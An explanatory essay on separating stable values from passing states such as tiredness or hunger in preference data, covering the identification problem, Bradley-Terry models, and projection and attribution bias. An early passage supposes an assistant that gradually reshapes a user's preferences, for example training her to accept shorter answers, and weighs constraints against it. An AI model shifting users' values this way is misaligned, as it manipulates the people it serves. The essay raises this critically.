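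Kanwal and Tran's more radical claim is that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including the interaction that is supposed to measure them. They cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment when the description gave survival rates rather than death rates, although the probabilities were identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. After choosing, people often come to like the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

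Ruth may have had no view about how long an explanation of p-values should be until the app showed her two. If so, her click didn't reveal an existing preference, though it may have helped create one.

This is a serious problem for detailed preferences, but a smaller one for values. Parents, schools and years of practice form people's values, and values formed this way are still there to be found. The medical experiments are consistent with this, since people presumably wanted to live whichever description they read, and the wording changed which option seemed to serve that goal. The evidence does undermine treating a single answer to a single question as a measure of something fixed. A value should stay the same when the question's wording or the person's mood changes.

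A system that talks to someone every day for years is a different case, because it can help form her values. Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint called reflective endorsement, which requires that a person approve of the whole course of interaction, judged by the preferences she has at the end. An assistant that had slowly taught Ruth to be content with three-sentence answers could satisfy this constraint, since she would approve. Another of their constraints might rule this out, because it limits how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline. In education, that baseline could be the influence of a human tutor.

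Watson saw the same difficulty in Frankfurt's theory. The citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to like their lives, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly. In a footnote, Watson admitted that the problem applies equally to his own account.

### A working definition

These tests support keeping the definition of a stable value as something a person cares about across many internal states and endorses on reflection, with two refinements. First, only the states she ordinarily passes through count. Second, she endorses something only if she judges it worth caring about when she has accurate information and is under no pressure, and reaches the same judgement in more than one mood.

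Each condition makes up for a weakness in the other. Endorsement excludes the radios and the unwilling smoker's cigarettes, while constancy excludes judgements that a person holds only during a craving or when drunk. Wanting to be moved by a desire, or having a policy of treating something as a reason, is good evidence of a value but isn't required. A smoker who is glad that he smokes, even when he isn't craving a cigarette, values smoking on this definition. Some people will find that hard to accept, but denying it would mean telling him what he ought to value.

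It will take a week or two to tell whether Marta's conviction is a value. If she still thinks eating meat is wrong after she has been hungry, tired and in a bad temper, it qualifies, even though it is new. Omar's case may never be settled, because he would spend his weekday evenings the same way whether he cared about his parents as much as ever but work crowded them out, or stopped caring until Sunday.

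The definition doesn't settle how to treat values that someone else has deliberately instilled, because these can meet both conditions. Under this definition, a baby has no stable values, though its wants still matter. The definition also provides no way to rank two values that both qualify, or to decide when a value should prevail over an urge. And the word "ordinarily" is vague. Extreme pain can make a person unable to think about anything else, including her children, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't value them. A value clearly has to survive ordinary tiredness, but people could reasonably disagree about whether it has to survive severe depression, which can last for months and change what a person thinks is worthwhile.

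## State-dependent utility and what choices leave undetermined

Economists can describe someone who wants different things in different conditions without calling her inconsistent, by letting the value of an outcome depend on the state in which she receives it. A state-dependent utility function, written u(x, s), gives the value of outcome x to a person in state s. Ruth picked the short answer at midnight and might pick the long one on Saturday. Both choices fit one such function if u(short, tired) > u(long, tired) and u(long, rested) > u(short, rested). But choices reveal much less about a utility function when it can vary with the state.

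In the simplest examples, s is a state of the world. Suppose that, compared with going without, an umbrella is worth 8 to a walker if it rains and -1 if it stays dry, because she has to carry it. If she puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent, the umbrella's expected utility is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (-1) = 1.7, so she takes it. At 10 per cent, its expected utility is -0.1, so she leaves it at home.

The same notation works if s is an internal state. A meal is worth a lot to someone who is hungry and little or nothing to someone who has just eaten. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs*, notes that insurance economists already commonly let utility depend on a person's health, and the economist Lasse Mononen lists the decision-maker's own health among the known examples of a "state of the world".

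The analogy has three limits. Anyone can see whether it is raining, but hunger and fatigue usually leave no record. The walker also has to guess the weather before she goes out, so her choice depends both on how likely she thinks rain is and on how much she minds getting wet, whereas Ruth was already tired when she clicked and only the developer was uncertain about her state. Finally, eating a meal removes the hunger that made it worth having, while opening an umbrella doesn't stop the rain.

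### Two explanations for the same bets

Suppose an economist watches someone bet on which state will occur. The bettor gives state s probability m(s), and she gets utility u(f(s), s) from a bet that pays f(s) in that state. The bet's expected utility is the sum of m(s) × u(f(s), s) over all states.

We can replace her belief with any other belief m'(s) that gives every state some chance, if we also replace her utility with u(x, s) × m(s)/m'(s). When we multiply the new belief by the new utility, m'(s) cancels and leaves m(s) × u(f(s), s), as before. Every bet therefore has the same expected utility under both descriptions, so both predict the same choices. Even a complete record of how she would choose between all possible bets wouldn't show which belief she holds. Decision theorists call this the identification problem. Identification in general is the question of whether the available data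 could in principle single out one of the rival explanations.

Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, illustrates it with a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a serious neurological illness. His wife privately believes he has a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. She will pay at most $10,000 for an insurance policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. At that price she gains $90,000 if he stays paralysed and loses $10,000 if he recovers. An observer who assumed that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases would conclude that she thinks recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis, which is a 90 per cent chance.

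But extra money is worth much more to her if her husband is well and can enjoy it with her. Suppose she gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering, and each dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he does. The possible loss then counts for 0.1 × 10,000 × 81 = 81,000, and the possible gain counts for 0.9 × 90,000 = 81,000, so $10,000 is her limit even though she thinks he will probably stay paralysed. Her limit would also be $10,000 if she thought his chance was 50 per cent and a dollar were worth nine times as much to her with him well. In all of these cases, she buys the policy if it costs less than $10,000 and refuses it if it costs more. A factor of 81 is extreme, but a smaller factor would also distort the inferred belief.

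The insurance company doesn't need to know which description is right, because it only wants to predict what she will pay. Tsakas then imagines that the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80 per cent, and that the employer uses the wife's belief to estimate that chance. An employer who inferred from her insurance decision that she believed the chance was 90 per cent would make a bad mistake.

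Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory derives probabilities from choices, avoided the problem by assuming that utility is the same in every state. In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, he called the problem serious but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". Many later researchers didn't notice that they were making this assumption. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, argues that they confused the claim that some state-independent utility function fits a person's choices, which choices can test, with the claim that this function is her actual one, which they can't. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* makes a similar criticism, that the choices alone don't make Savage's probabilities unique.

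Choices do sometimes reveal that utility varies with the state. Baccelli describes a surgeon, Mr Smith, who bets on whether an operation will save his wife, and considers four ways in which her death might change what money is worth to him:

- The cautious husband would take fewer risks if she died. He gives the operation a 50 per cent chance of failing. With a prize of 100 at stake, he would still rather bet on an event with a 10 per cent chance, in which she lives, than on failure. With a prize of 9 he would rather bet on failure.
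- The ascetic husband would give up worldly things and prefer less money to more.
- The devastated husband would stop caring about money altogether. His bets make him look certain that the operation will succeed, although he thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance.
- The downhearted husband would enjoy each dollar half as much. He too thinks the chances are even, but his bets suggest that he puts success at two in three.

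An observer could tell that something was wrong with the cautious and ascetic husbands, because their bets violate Savage's axioms. The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every axiom, so an observer couldn't tell from their bets. Choices can therefore reveal a state that reverses someone's preferences, but may not reveal one that only makes everything matter half as much. Baccelli stresses that the same difficulty affects anyone who wants to find out a person's utility, because bets alone can't separate it from the person's beliefs.

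### Remedies for the identification problem

Economists have proposed several ways to tell the descriptions apart, all of which need more than ordinary bets on the original states. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. For example, an interviewer could ask the wife what she would pay for the policy if her husband's chance of recovery were 50 per cent. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she should answer $50,000. If it is worth 81 times as much with him well, she should answer about $1,220. From the second answer, the interviewer could infer the factor of 81, and then use the $10,000 she is actually willing to pay to work out that she believes he has a 10 per cent chance.

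Her answer is only as good as her ability to imagine a situation she isn't in. The approach of Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) has the same limitation, because it has people compare lotteries received in different states. The wife might have to say whether she would rather have $1,000 with her husband well or $50,000 with him paralysed, a choice nobody can actually offer her. Edi Karni later devised a mechanism whose estimate gets closer to a person's actual belief as the payments grow without limit. Tsakas objects that an experimenter would have to make enormous payments or fall back on hypothetical ones.

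Jacques Drèze took a different approach in 1961, using situations in which people can influence which state occurs. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) disputes the common view that the problem can be solved only in such situations. People can rarely influence the weather, but they can often influence their internal states. Ruth, for example, can take a nap or put off her reading until Saturday. The trouble she takes to be rested before she studies would be some evidence of how much more studying is worth to her when she is rested.

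Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, uses information instead. He shows that an analyst can determine both beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other. If the analyst already knows how the signals relate to the states, one treatment is enough. The method suits repeated decisions, such as hiring, approving loans and giving medical advice. Tsakas points out that it can't handle a one-off event like the husband's recovery, because it needs many independent observations.

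Lu also assumes that signals affect beliefs but not tastes, according to *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), UC Irvine's announcement of a talk he gave. This assumption is reasonable for a credit report, which changes what a loan officer believes about an applicant but not how much she minds a default. It is much less reasonable for internal states. A person learns from a pang of hunger that she is hungry, but the pang is also part of what makes her want to eat.

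Tsakas's own method is to ask the wife about what he calls a proxy, something whose outcome doesn't matter to her once she knows how her husband is. Suppose the husband enters a clinical trial in which he has a 50 per cent chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The wife says that if he recovers, there is an 80 per cent chance that he had the drug, and if he stays paralysed, a 40 per cent chance. In each case, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so a dollar is worth the same to her whether it was the drug or the placebo, and her answer is undistorted.

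Her belief about his recovery follows from these two answers. Let p be the probability she gives to his recovering in the trial. Averaged over both outcomes, the chance that he had the drug must equal the known 50 per cent, so 0.8p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.5, and p = 0.25. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since half of all patients get the placebo, his chance of recovering on it is 0.05/0.5, or 10 per cent. A placebo doesn't change his chance of recovering, so 10 per cent is also the chance she gave him before anyone mentioned a trial.

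The method still rests on assumptions that the wife's choices can't verify. It assumes that she doesn't mind which treatment her husband had, which would be false if the drug had nasty side effects. It also assumes that she accepts the 50 per cent figure and believes that a placebo does nothing. The advantage is that a researcher can look for a proxy that makes these assumptions believable, whereas nobody could believe that she has no stake in her husband's recovery.

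*Identification of misreported beliefs* (Tsakas, 2021) shows that one extra choice can reveal the direction in which a reported belief is wrong, which is enough for some purposes. Suppose a Democrat has reported how likely she thinks her party's candidate is to win. A researcher then lets her choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings her a prize and the campaign a donation, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the prize and tails only the donation. If she values a prize more when her candidate wins, she will want to receive it when the campaign also gets the donation, because the donation makes winning more likely. Valuing the prize more in that case would also have led her to overstate the candidate's chances in her earlier report. Choosing the first toss therefore indicates an overstatement, choosing the second an understatement, and indifference an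 accurate report.

In an earlier version of the proxy paper, Tsakas (2023) proves that an analyst who knows a person's belief exactly can compare the value of a dollar across states. The analyst can then say that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to the wife if her husband recovers, but still can't tell from her bets how much she would gain from the recovery itself. Adding any constant to the utility of every outcome in one state changes the expected utility of every bet by the same amount, so it changes none of her choices.

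### From bets to preference data

These papers study bets, not reward models. The conclusions below are inferences from applying similar algebra to the Bradley-Terry formula, and the economists did not report them.

Suppose a developer knows when Ruth is tired and fits separate scores for each state. When she is tired, the short answer keeps its earlier score of 1.5 and the long one keeps its 0.5, which gives a 73 per cent chance that she picks the short one. When she is rested, the short answer scores 1 and the long one 3, which gives an 88 per cent chance that she picks the long one. Only the gap between two scores affects the prediction, so the developer can add any amount b(s) to every score in state s, with a different amount for each state, without changing the probability of any choice made within a state.

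The developer therefore can't tell from Ruth's clicks whether a short answer at midnight does her more good than a long answer on Saturday. To find out, they might offer her a choice at midnight between reading something now and reading it at the weekend. But she would make that choice while tired, and people often misjudge what they will want in another state.

Differences in the strength of preferences are also uncertain. People choose more consistently in some states than in others, and a factor k(s) can represent this in the formula:

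P(A over B in state s) = 1/(1 + exp(-k(s) × (u(A, s) - u(B, s)))).

A large k(s) means Ruth nearly always picks the option she prefers, and a k(s) close to zero means she picks almost at random. Her choices depend only on k(s) times the utility gap. If she picks the short answer 73 per cent of the time when tired, the gap could be 1 with k(s) equal to 1, or 2 with k(s) equal to 0.5. So she may have a mild preference for brevity and choose carefully, or a strong one and click carelessly. This resembles the ambiguity in the wife's bets, where the unknown multiplier was the wife's belief.

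The ordinary Bradley-Terry model sets k(s) to 1 in every state. This makes the gaps comparable, but only by assuming that choices are equally noisy in all states, just as Savage made beliefs identifiable by assuming that utility is the same in all states. The equal-noise assumption probably fails when people are tired, since they are more likely to click without reading.

None of this matters if the assistant knows Ruth's state and only has to pick the better answer for it. Adding a constant to the utilities within a state, or multiplying them by a positive number, can't reverse the ranking of two answers, so her choices show which answer she prefers when tired and which when rested.

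It matters a great deal if one decision has to serve both states. Suppose the app allows a single default length, and Ruth uses the app on three tired evenings and two free mornings a week. If her choices are equally noisy in both states, her clicks imply that short answers are better by 1 on each evening and long answers are better by 2 on each morning, so long answers win by 4 to 3. But if her tired choices are half as consistent as her rested ones, the same clicks imply a gap of 2 on each evening, and short answers win by 6 to 4.

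Prices could put the two preferences on a common scale. Suppose Ruth would pay 50 cents for the short answer when she is tired and $2 for the long one when she is rested. If a dollar is worth about the same to her in both states, her preference for the long answer is four times as strong. That assumption is fair for Ruth, who will probably spend the money on another day, but it was badly wrong for the wife. The developer still has to make an assumption, but can choose one that is easier to defend than equal noise, much as Tsakas does in choosing a proxy.

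So far the developer has known when Ruth was tired, but usually nobody records it. If she picks the short answer on 60 of 100 occasions, she may have been tired on exactly those 60. Or she may have been tired on 50, and picked the short answer on 45 of those and 15 of the others. Or tiredness may have made no difference, and she had a 60 per cent chance of picking the short answer whether tired or not. The total is the same in every case, so the developer can't estimate how strongly tiredness affects her without also estimating how often she is tired. The developer is somewhat better off than the economist, because a researcher could measure, at least roughly, how often Ruth is tired, whereas the wife's belief is private.

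### Wants that change as people satisfy them

Hunger is more complicated because the person's own choice changes the state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) model this precisely in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. In their model, each bodily variable, such as glucose or temperature, has an ideal level called its set point. An animal's drive measures how far its body is from its set points, and the reward from an outcome is how much it reduces that drive.

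With a single variable, the drive can be the squared distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10, the animal's current level is 4, and a meal raises the level by 5. Before the meal, the distance is 6 and the drive is 36. Afterward, the level is 9, the distance is 1 and the drive is 1, so the meal gives a reward of 36 - 1 = 35. A second, identical meal takes the level from 9 to 14. The distance is now 4 and the drive is 16, so the reward is 1 - 16 = -15.

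The meal and the set point are the same as before, but the change in level has turned a large positive reward into a negative one. Once the level drops back to 4, the meal is worth 35 again. A satiable want behaves this way, weakening as the person satisfies it and later returning. A score attached to the meal alone can't represent this, and the average of the two rewards, 10, is wrong on both occasions.

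Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal which discounts future rewards will maximize its total reward by minimizing its discounted deviations from the set point. On this theory, an animal that seeks food at noon and refuses it an hour later is pursuing the same goal both times.

To predict the value of a meal, a developer would also need to know about the animal's other needs. In the general version of the model, the drive is the m-th root of the sum of the distances, each raised to the power n. With n = 4 and m = 2, this gives the squared distance when there is only one variable. Suppose the animal is also thirsty, with its water level 6 below the set point. The drive is the square root of 6⁴ + 6⁴, about 50.9, before the meal and the square root of 1⁴ + 6⁴, about 36.0, afterwards. The same meal at the same level of hunger is worth about 15 instead of 35. The model was partly designed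 to capture this effect, because animal experiments had found that one strong need suppresses others.

Keramati and Gutkin simulate an older experiment that shows how easily an observer could misread a falling rate of choice. Researchers trained thirsty animals to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water to the mouth for one group and straight into the stomach for the other. The animals that could drink began pecking the yellow key regularly, but later pecked it less and less. The others never pecked it regularly. In the model, the groups differ because animals use an outcome's taste and feel in the mouth to judge how much it will help, and water piped into the stomach has neither.

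The animals that could drink pecked both keys less, the green one because it no longer brought water and the yellow one because they were no longer thirsty. A log of pecks would show the decline in each case but not the reason for it. Similarly, a developer who notices that someone has stopped asking for recipes can't tell from this alone whether the recipes were bad or the person has had enough to eat.

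Animals also sometimes eat more than they need. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus for very palatable food that doesn't depend on the animal's level. With a bonus of 20, the second meal in the example would be worth 5 instead of -15, and the animal would eat it. Estimating its set point from the level at which it stopped eating would then give too high a figure.

Not everyone accepts the idea of a fixed set point. On one rival theory, called predictive homeostasis or allostasis, the set point shifts in anticipation of what the body will need. On another, there is no set point, only a level at which opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a balance can have the same mathematical description as a set point. Their model also makes the testable prediction that a big enough meal has negative value, because it overshoots the set point. In several earlier models,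 reward was the size of an outcome multiplied by how deprived the animal was, so a bigger meal was always better for a hungry animal. Keramati and Gutkin built their model for physiological needs and tested it mainly in simulations, so applying it to a want like Ruth's wish for short answers is speculative.

If set points can move, the identification problem returns in another form, because only the distance from the set point enters the formula. An animal at level 4 with a set point of 10 gets the same reward from any meal as an animal at level 6 with a set point of 12. Suppose someone eats 2 units more than usual one week and then goes back to normal. She may have started the week 2 units hungrier, which is a passing state. Or her set point may have risen by 2, a lasting change that required extra food only until she reached the new level. If her body uses up food at the same rate in both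 cases, a complete list of her meals fits both explanations. Telling them apart would require measuring the level itself, for example with a blood test.

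## Telling a passing state from impatience, noise and a change of values

Tiredness is only one reason Ruth might pick the short answer on Tuesday night and the long one on Saturday morning. She might also give extra weight to whatever helps her immediately, click somewhat at random, respond to how the app laid out the answers, or have come to care more about statistics during the week. Two choices give a developer little basis for preferring one explanation, but a longer record can help because each explanation predicts a different pattern.

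### Five causes and their patterns

The effect of an internal state returns whenever the state returns. If tiredness is the cause, Ruth should pick short answers on Tuesday night, long ones on Saturday morning and short ones again the next time she is tired. The third choice matters because the first two would also fit a change in her values.

Suppose she makes eight choices, four tired and four rested, and picks the short answer every time she is tired and the long one every time she is rested. If her choices follow her state 90 per cent of the time, the probability of this record is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. If she clicks at random, it is 1 in 256. The record is about 110 times as likely if her choices follow her state than if she clicks at random. After only two choices, the ratio is about 3 (0.81 to 0.25).

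Eight choices still wouldn't show that tiredness is responsible. If Ruth is tired only at night, and at night she reads on her phone, the small screen could explain the same choices. A developer would need to see what she chooses when she is tired at a laptop or rested on her phone.

Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. In a model that the economist David Laibson popularised in 1997, a person multiplies the value of everything that comes later by a number β below 1. Suppose the effort of the long answer is worth -3 to Ruth straight away and the understanding it brings is worth 7 by the time of the exam, while the short answer is worth 1 straight away. If β is 0.5 and she chooses on the spot, the long answer is worth -3 + 0.5 × 7 = 0.5 to her, so she picks the short one. If she chooses on Tuesday for Saturday, all of these effects are in the future, so the long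 answer is worth 0.5 × (7 - 3) = 2 and the short one 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and she orders the long one. When Saturday comes she will want to switch, even if she is as rested as when she ordered. Some models describe this as a conflict between two selves.

A well-known 2002 paper on deadlines and procrastination no longer counts as evidence of present bias. Its journal retracted it in September 2026, days after investigators published analyses showing that someone had tampered with the data (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering*, 2026).

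Random error produces reversals that don't depend on the person's state or the date. They are most common when the options are nearly equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person picks the lower-scoring of two answers about 38 times in 100 when the scores differ by 0.5, and about 5 times in 100 when they differ by 3. Random error can also make a person reverse her choice within minutes, which a change of values would rarely do.

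In a framing effect, a person's choice depends on how the options are presented, such as their wording, their order or the other options shown. In the attraction effect, for example, one of two options becomes more popular when people also see a third that is clearly worse than it. If the app also showed Ruth a rambling two-page version of the long answer, the one-page version might look better to her. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2023) paid people under a scheme that rewarded choosing quickly and let them revise the choice later, and found that the effect first rose and then fell as time passed. So whether a developer records a framing effect may depend on how many seconds the person had to choose.

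A real change of values shifts a person's choices in one direction, and the shift lasts through all her ordinary states. Marta, for example, should still refuse bacon a year after her visit to the slaughterhouse. But new information can have the same effect without any change in values. A man who learns he is allergic to peanuts stops buying them for good, though he values his health no more than before. A long depression can also look like a change of values until it lifts. And if the data come from an AI system the person uses every day, the system may have caused the change.

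| Cause | Pattern in repeated data | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state | The choice switches when the state begins, switches back when it ends, and switches again when it returns | Anything that always accompanies the state, such as reading on a phone at night |
| Present bias | The person chooses one option for later and the other for now, in the same state | A state that the nearby option sets off, such as appetite at the sight of food |
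| Random error | Reversals follow neither state nor date, happen even minutes apart, and mostly involve nearly equal options | A state that comes and goes quickly and leaves no record |
| Framing | The choice follows the wording, the order or the other options | A state that coincides with a different layout |
| Change of values | The choice shifts once and stays shifted in every ordinary state | New information, new circumstances, or a state that lasts for months |

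These causes can also occur together. A tired person may be both more impatient and more careless, so a developer who finds signs of one cause in the data hasn't ruled out the others.

### Hungry office workers and women in labour

Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen separated the effects of present and future hunger in *Predicting Hunger* (1998). They asked office workers to choose a healthy snack, such as fruit, or an unhealthy one, such as a chocolate bar, to receive a week later. Some workers chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when people tend to be hungry. The researchers also varied which of these two times the snack would arrive. The percentages who ordered an unhealthy snack were as follows.

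| | Snack due when hungry | Snack due when full |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Chose while full | 56 | 26 |

The differences across each row are sensible. Workers expected to want richer food if they were going to be hungry, so the share of unhealthy orders changed by 30 to 36 percentage points with the time of delivery. The differences down each column are harder to justify. Hunger at the time of ordering had no bearing on how hungry anyone would be a week later, but it raised the share of unhealthy orders by 16 to 22 points.

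When the snacks arrived, the researchers let the workers change their minds, and far more of them took an unhealthy snack than had ordered one. Some people both ordered and received their snack after lunch, so a change in hunger can't explain why they switched. Present bias can explain it, because the chocolate had been a week away and was now immediate. But a chocolate bar on the desk may also create a new appetite, in which case the cause is a passing state. The two explanations are difficult to separate whenever people can see or smell the immediate option.

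In *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (1984), Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked a small group of women how much they wanted to avoid anaesthesia and how much they wanted to avoid pain. He asked them about a month before they gave birth, at several stages of labour, and a month afterwards. A month before the birth and in early labour, the women tended to prefer avoiding anaesthesia. Their preferences shifted suddenly towards avoiding pain in active labour, and had shifted back a month after the birth.

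The final measurement is the strongest evidence against a change of values. If Christensen-Szalanski had stopped measuring in the delivery room, his data would have been consistent with the women learning what labour was like and permanently revising their priorities. Random error is also a poor explanation, because it wouldn't move most of a group in the same direction at the same stage.

Christensen-Szalanski explained the reversal by the way people discount the future, which is close to present bias. In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein objected that discounting should have led some women to change their minds as labour approached. The women's preferences changed only once the pain was severe, which suggests that the pain caused the change, rather than the approach of labour. Loewenstein's explanation fits the timing better, though the group was too small to establish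 exactly when preferences change.

The women went back to their original preference, but that doesn't show that their requests for pain relief were mistakes. A woman isn't in labor a month before or after the birth, and she may misjudge how bad the pain is, just as the office workers misjudged their hunger.

### Projection bias

Projection bias is the tendency to expect one's future wants to resemble one's present wants more than they will. Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin gave it a formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), and Olssen and Rafey (2020) explain it in *Recitation 10*, their teaching notes for an economics course at MIT. A person who is now in state s predicts that consuming c in a future state s' will be worth

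û(c, s') = (1 - α) × u(c, s') + α × u(c, s).

Here u is the true utility and α, a number from 0 to 1, is the degree of the bias. The person predicts correctly if α is 0 and expects to feel exactly as she does now if α is 1.

Suppose Ruth's app asks her at midnight how long its answers should be on Saturday. As in the earlier example, a short answer is worth 1.5 to her when she is tired and 1 when she is rested, and a long answer is worth 0.5 when she is tired and 3 when she is rested. If α is 0.75, she predicts that on Saturday a long answer will be worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.125 and a short one 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.375. She chooses short answers, although a long one will be worth 2 more to her. If α is 0.5, she predicts 1.75 for a long answer and 1.25 for a short one, and correctly chooses long answers. The two predictions are equal when α is 2/3.

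The snack percentages give a crude estimate of α. If each percentage rises in proportion to how appealing an unhealthy snack seems, the effect of future hunger should be proportional to 1 - α and the effect of present hunger to α. The average effects are 33 points for future hunger and 19 for present hunger, so α is about 19/52, or 0.37. With that α, Ruth would order the long answer for Saturday even at midnight. She would get it wrong only if the long answer's advantage on Saturday were below about 0.6 instead of 2.

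Encouragingly, this suggests that people can partly correct for how they feel when asked about a particular future occasion. But nobody asked Ruth about Saturday when she typed "short answers, please", so nothing prompted her to correct for how she felt. The estimate also comes from one study of snacks. Applying it to Ruth assumes that her tired and rested utilities are on a common scale, which choices alone can't establish.

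### Attribution bias

Attribution bias is the tendency to credit a thing itself with value that came from the state in which one experienced it. Someone who first tries a restaurant when very hungry may go on thinking the food is excellent, and someone who watches a film when exhausted may remember it as dull. This makes it less reliable to wait and ask people when they are calm, which is an obvious response to projection bias.

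Olssen and Rafey's formula resembles the one for projection bias, but a past state replaces the present one. A person who is now in state s, and was in state s₀ when she last consumed c, judges its value to be

û(c, s) = (1 - γ) × u(c, s) + γ × u(c, s₀),

where γ, again from 0 to 1, is the degree of attribution bias.

In their example, Maddie is deciding on a cool day whether to run or go to the gym. A run is worth 10 to her in cool weather and 5 in hot weather, and the gym is worth 7 and 6, so she should run. But she last did both in the heat, so she judges a run to be worth 10 - 5γ and the gym 7 - γ. If γ is 0.8, these come to 6 and 6.2, and she goes to the gym. She makes the wrong choice whenever γ is above 3/4. If she had last run on a cool day, she would correctly judge a run to be worth 10 and choose it for any γ.

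Maddie isn't hot when she makes the mistake. The weather when she chooses is the same as the weather she is choosing for, so projection bias can't affect her. If asked, she would calmly say that she prefers the gym. A developer who discarded everything she said on hot days would still keep that remark.

Maddie's preference also differs from an ordinary state effect because it doesn't switch back when the heat ends. It depends on the weather the last time she ran, so two people with identical tastes can give different answers on the same cool morning. Without a record of their earlier runs, a developer would conclude that one of them likes running and the other doesn't. If Maddie happened to run on a cool day, her preference would change and stay changed for a while, which could look like a change of values.

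### Fatigue in the classroom

Attribution bias from fatigue may have affected thousands of students at West Point, the United States Military Academy. First-year students there take required courses at times the academy assigns. *Attribution Bias in Major Decisions* (Haggag, Patterson and colleagues, 2019) used these timetables to study which subject students later chose to specialise in. Students with a 7:30 a.m. class in a subject were roughly 10 per cent less likely to choose it than those who took the same course later in the day. If 100 of every 1,000 students with a later class chose the subject, about 90 of every 1,000 with the early class would.

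Classes immediately before a course had a similar effect. UCLA Anderson Review's *Lifelong Decisions Based on a Momentary Mood* reports that each additional one reduced the probability of choosing the subject by about 12 per cent. The study's data covered more than 18,000 students between 2001 and 2017. This result helps to separate fatigue from the time of day, since a student can be tired at eleven in the morning after two other classes.

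Students usually choose their subject in the first semester of their second year, long after the tiredness of any particular class has passed. They may have remembered chemistry as boring when they had been too tired to enjoy it. They may also have learned less at 7:30 and sensibly avoided a subject in which they were behind. This second explanation is less likely because the researchers found that the effect remained after they controlled for grades in that course and later ones. Still, a timetable is only an indirect measure of fatigue, and grades are an imperfect measure of learning.

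Ruth is in much the same position, since she does most of her statistics late at night. If someone asks her on a free morning how she likes the subject, she may say it is rather tedious. She would be rested, sincere and under no pressure, but she would lack the accurate information that the working definition of a stable value also requires, because she wouldn't know how much of the tedium came from working late.

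### Surprise that outlasts the moment

The best-known test of attribution bias, Haggag, Pope and colleagues' *Attribution Bias in Consumer Choice* (2019), studied thirst and visits to a theme park, but it may have been retracted. A publication index at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics lists it as retracted without giving a reason, while its entry in the database EconPapers showed no retraction in March 2025. Neither record includes a notice from the journal, so it is safer not to rely on the paper's results. Kareem Haggag is the only member of the group who also worked on the West Point study, which used different data.

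*Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) provides stronger experimental evidence. The passing state in its experiments was surprise. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch assumed that an outcome feels better if it beats a person's expectations and worse if it falls short, and asked whether people later mistake this feeling for the quality of the thing itself.

In their model, v is the true value of an experience, E is the value the person expected, and η is the weight of surprise in how the experience feels. A pleasant surprise feels like v + η × (v - E). A person with attribution bias remembers the feeling correctly but assumes that surprise had a smaller weight, η̂. When the outcome beats expectations, she infers the value

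v̂ = v + ((η - η̂)/(1 + η̂)) × (v - E).

Say a meal is worth 6 to a diner who expected 4, and η is 1. The meal feels like 6 + 2 = 8. If she ignores surprise (η̂ = 0), she concludes that the meal was worth 8. If she allows for half the true weight of surprise (η̂ = 0.5), she concludes that it was worth about 6.7. Disappointments distort her judgement more than pleasant surprises do if losses weigh more heavily than gains. If losses count double, a meal worth 2 to the same diner feels like 2 - 4 = -2. If she ignores surprise, she concludes that it was worth -2, which is 4 too low, whereas her estimate for the first meal was 2 too high.

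In the first experiment, participants listened to book reviews online and marked each one as positive or negative. In one version, an irritating noise made from a high-pitched tone and the sound of a fork scraping a record played over the reviews. Some participants were told from the start which version they would do, and only about that version. A second group learned about both versions and flipped a digital coin. Everyone then classified eight reviews.

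At least eight hours later, participants returned and said how many more reviews they would classify for each of five payments, from 50 cents to $2.50. They knew they would get the same version as before. A random draw decided whether they had to do the work, which gave them a reason to answer carefully. The table shows the average number of reviews that the 803 people in the analysis offered to classify.

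| How participants got their version | Without the noise | With the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Knew from the start | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Coin flip | 28.6 | 17.6 |
| 99 per cent chance of getting it | 24.2 | 21.4 |

People who won a coin flip to avoid the noise offered to do about 18 per cent more work than people who had never expected it. Those who lost the flip offered to do about 21 per cent less than people who had always expected the noise. To classify 25 reviews, people who knew from the start whether they would hear the noise wanted $1.50 without it and $1.70 with it. People assigned by coin flip wanted $1.20 and $2.30. The brief surprise had raised the apparent cost of the noise from 20 cents to $1.10.

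Hearing about a quieter version might make the noisy one seem worse even without surprise. The participants with a 99 per cent chance served as a check on this. Like the coin-flip group, they heard about both versions, but they had little reason to be surprised, and their answers were close to those of people who knew from the start.

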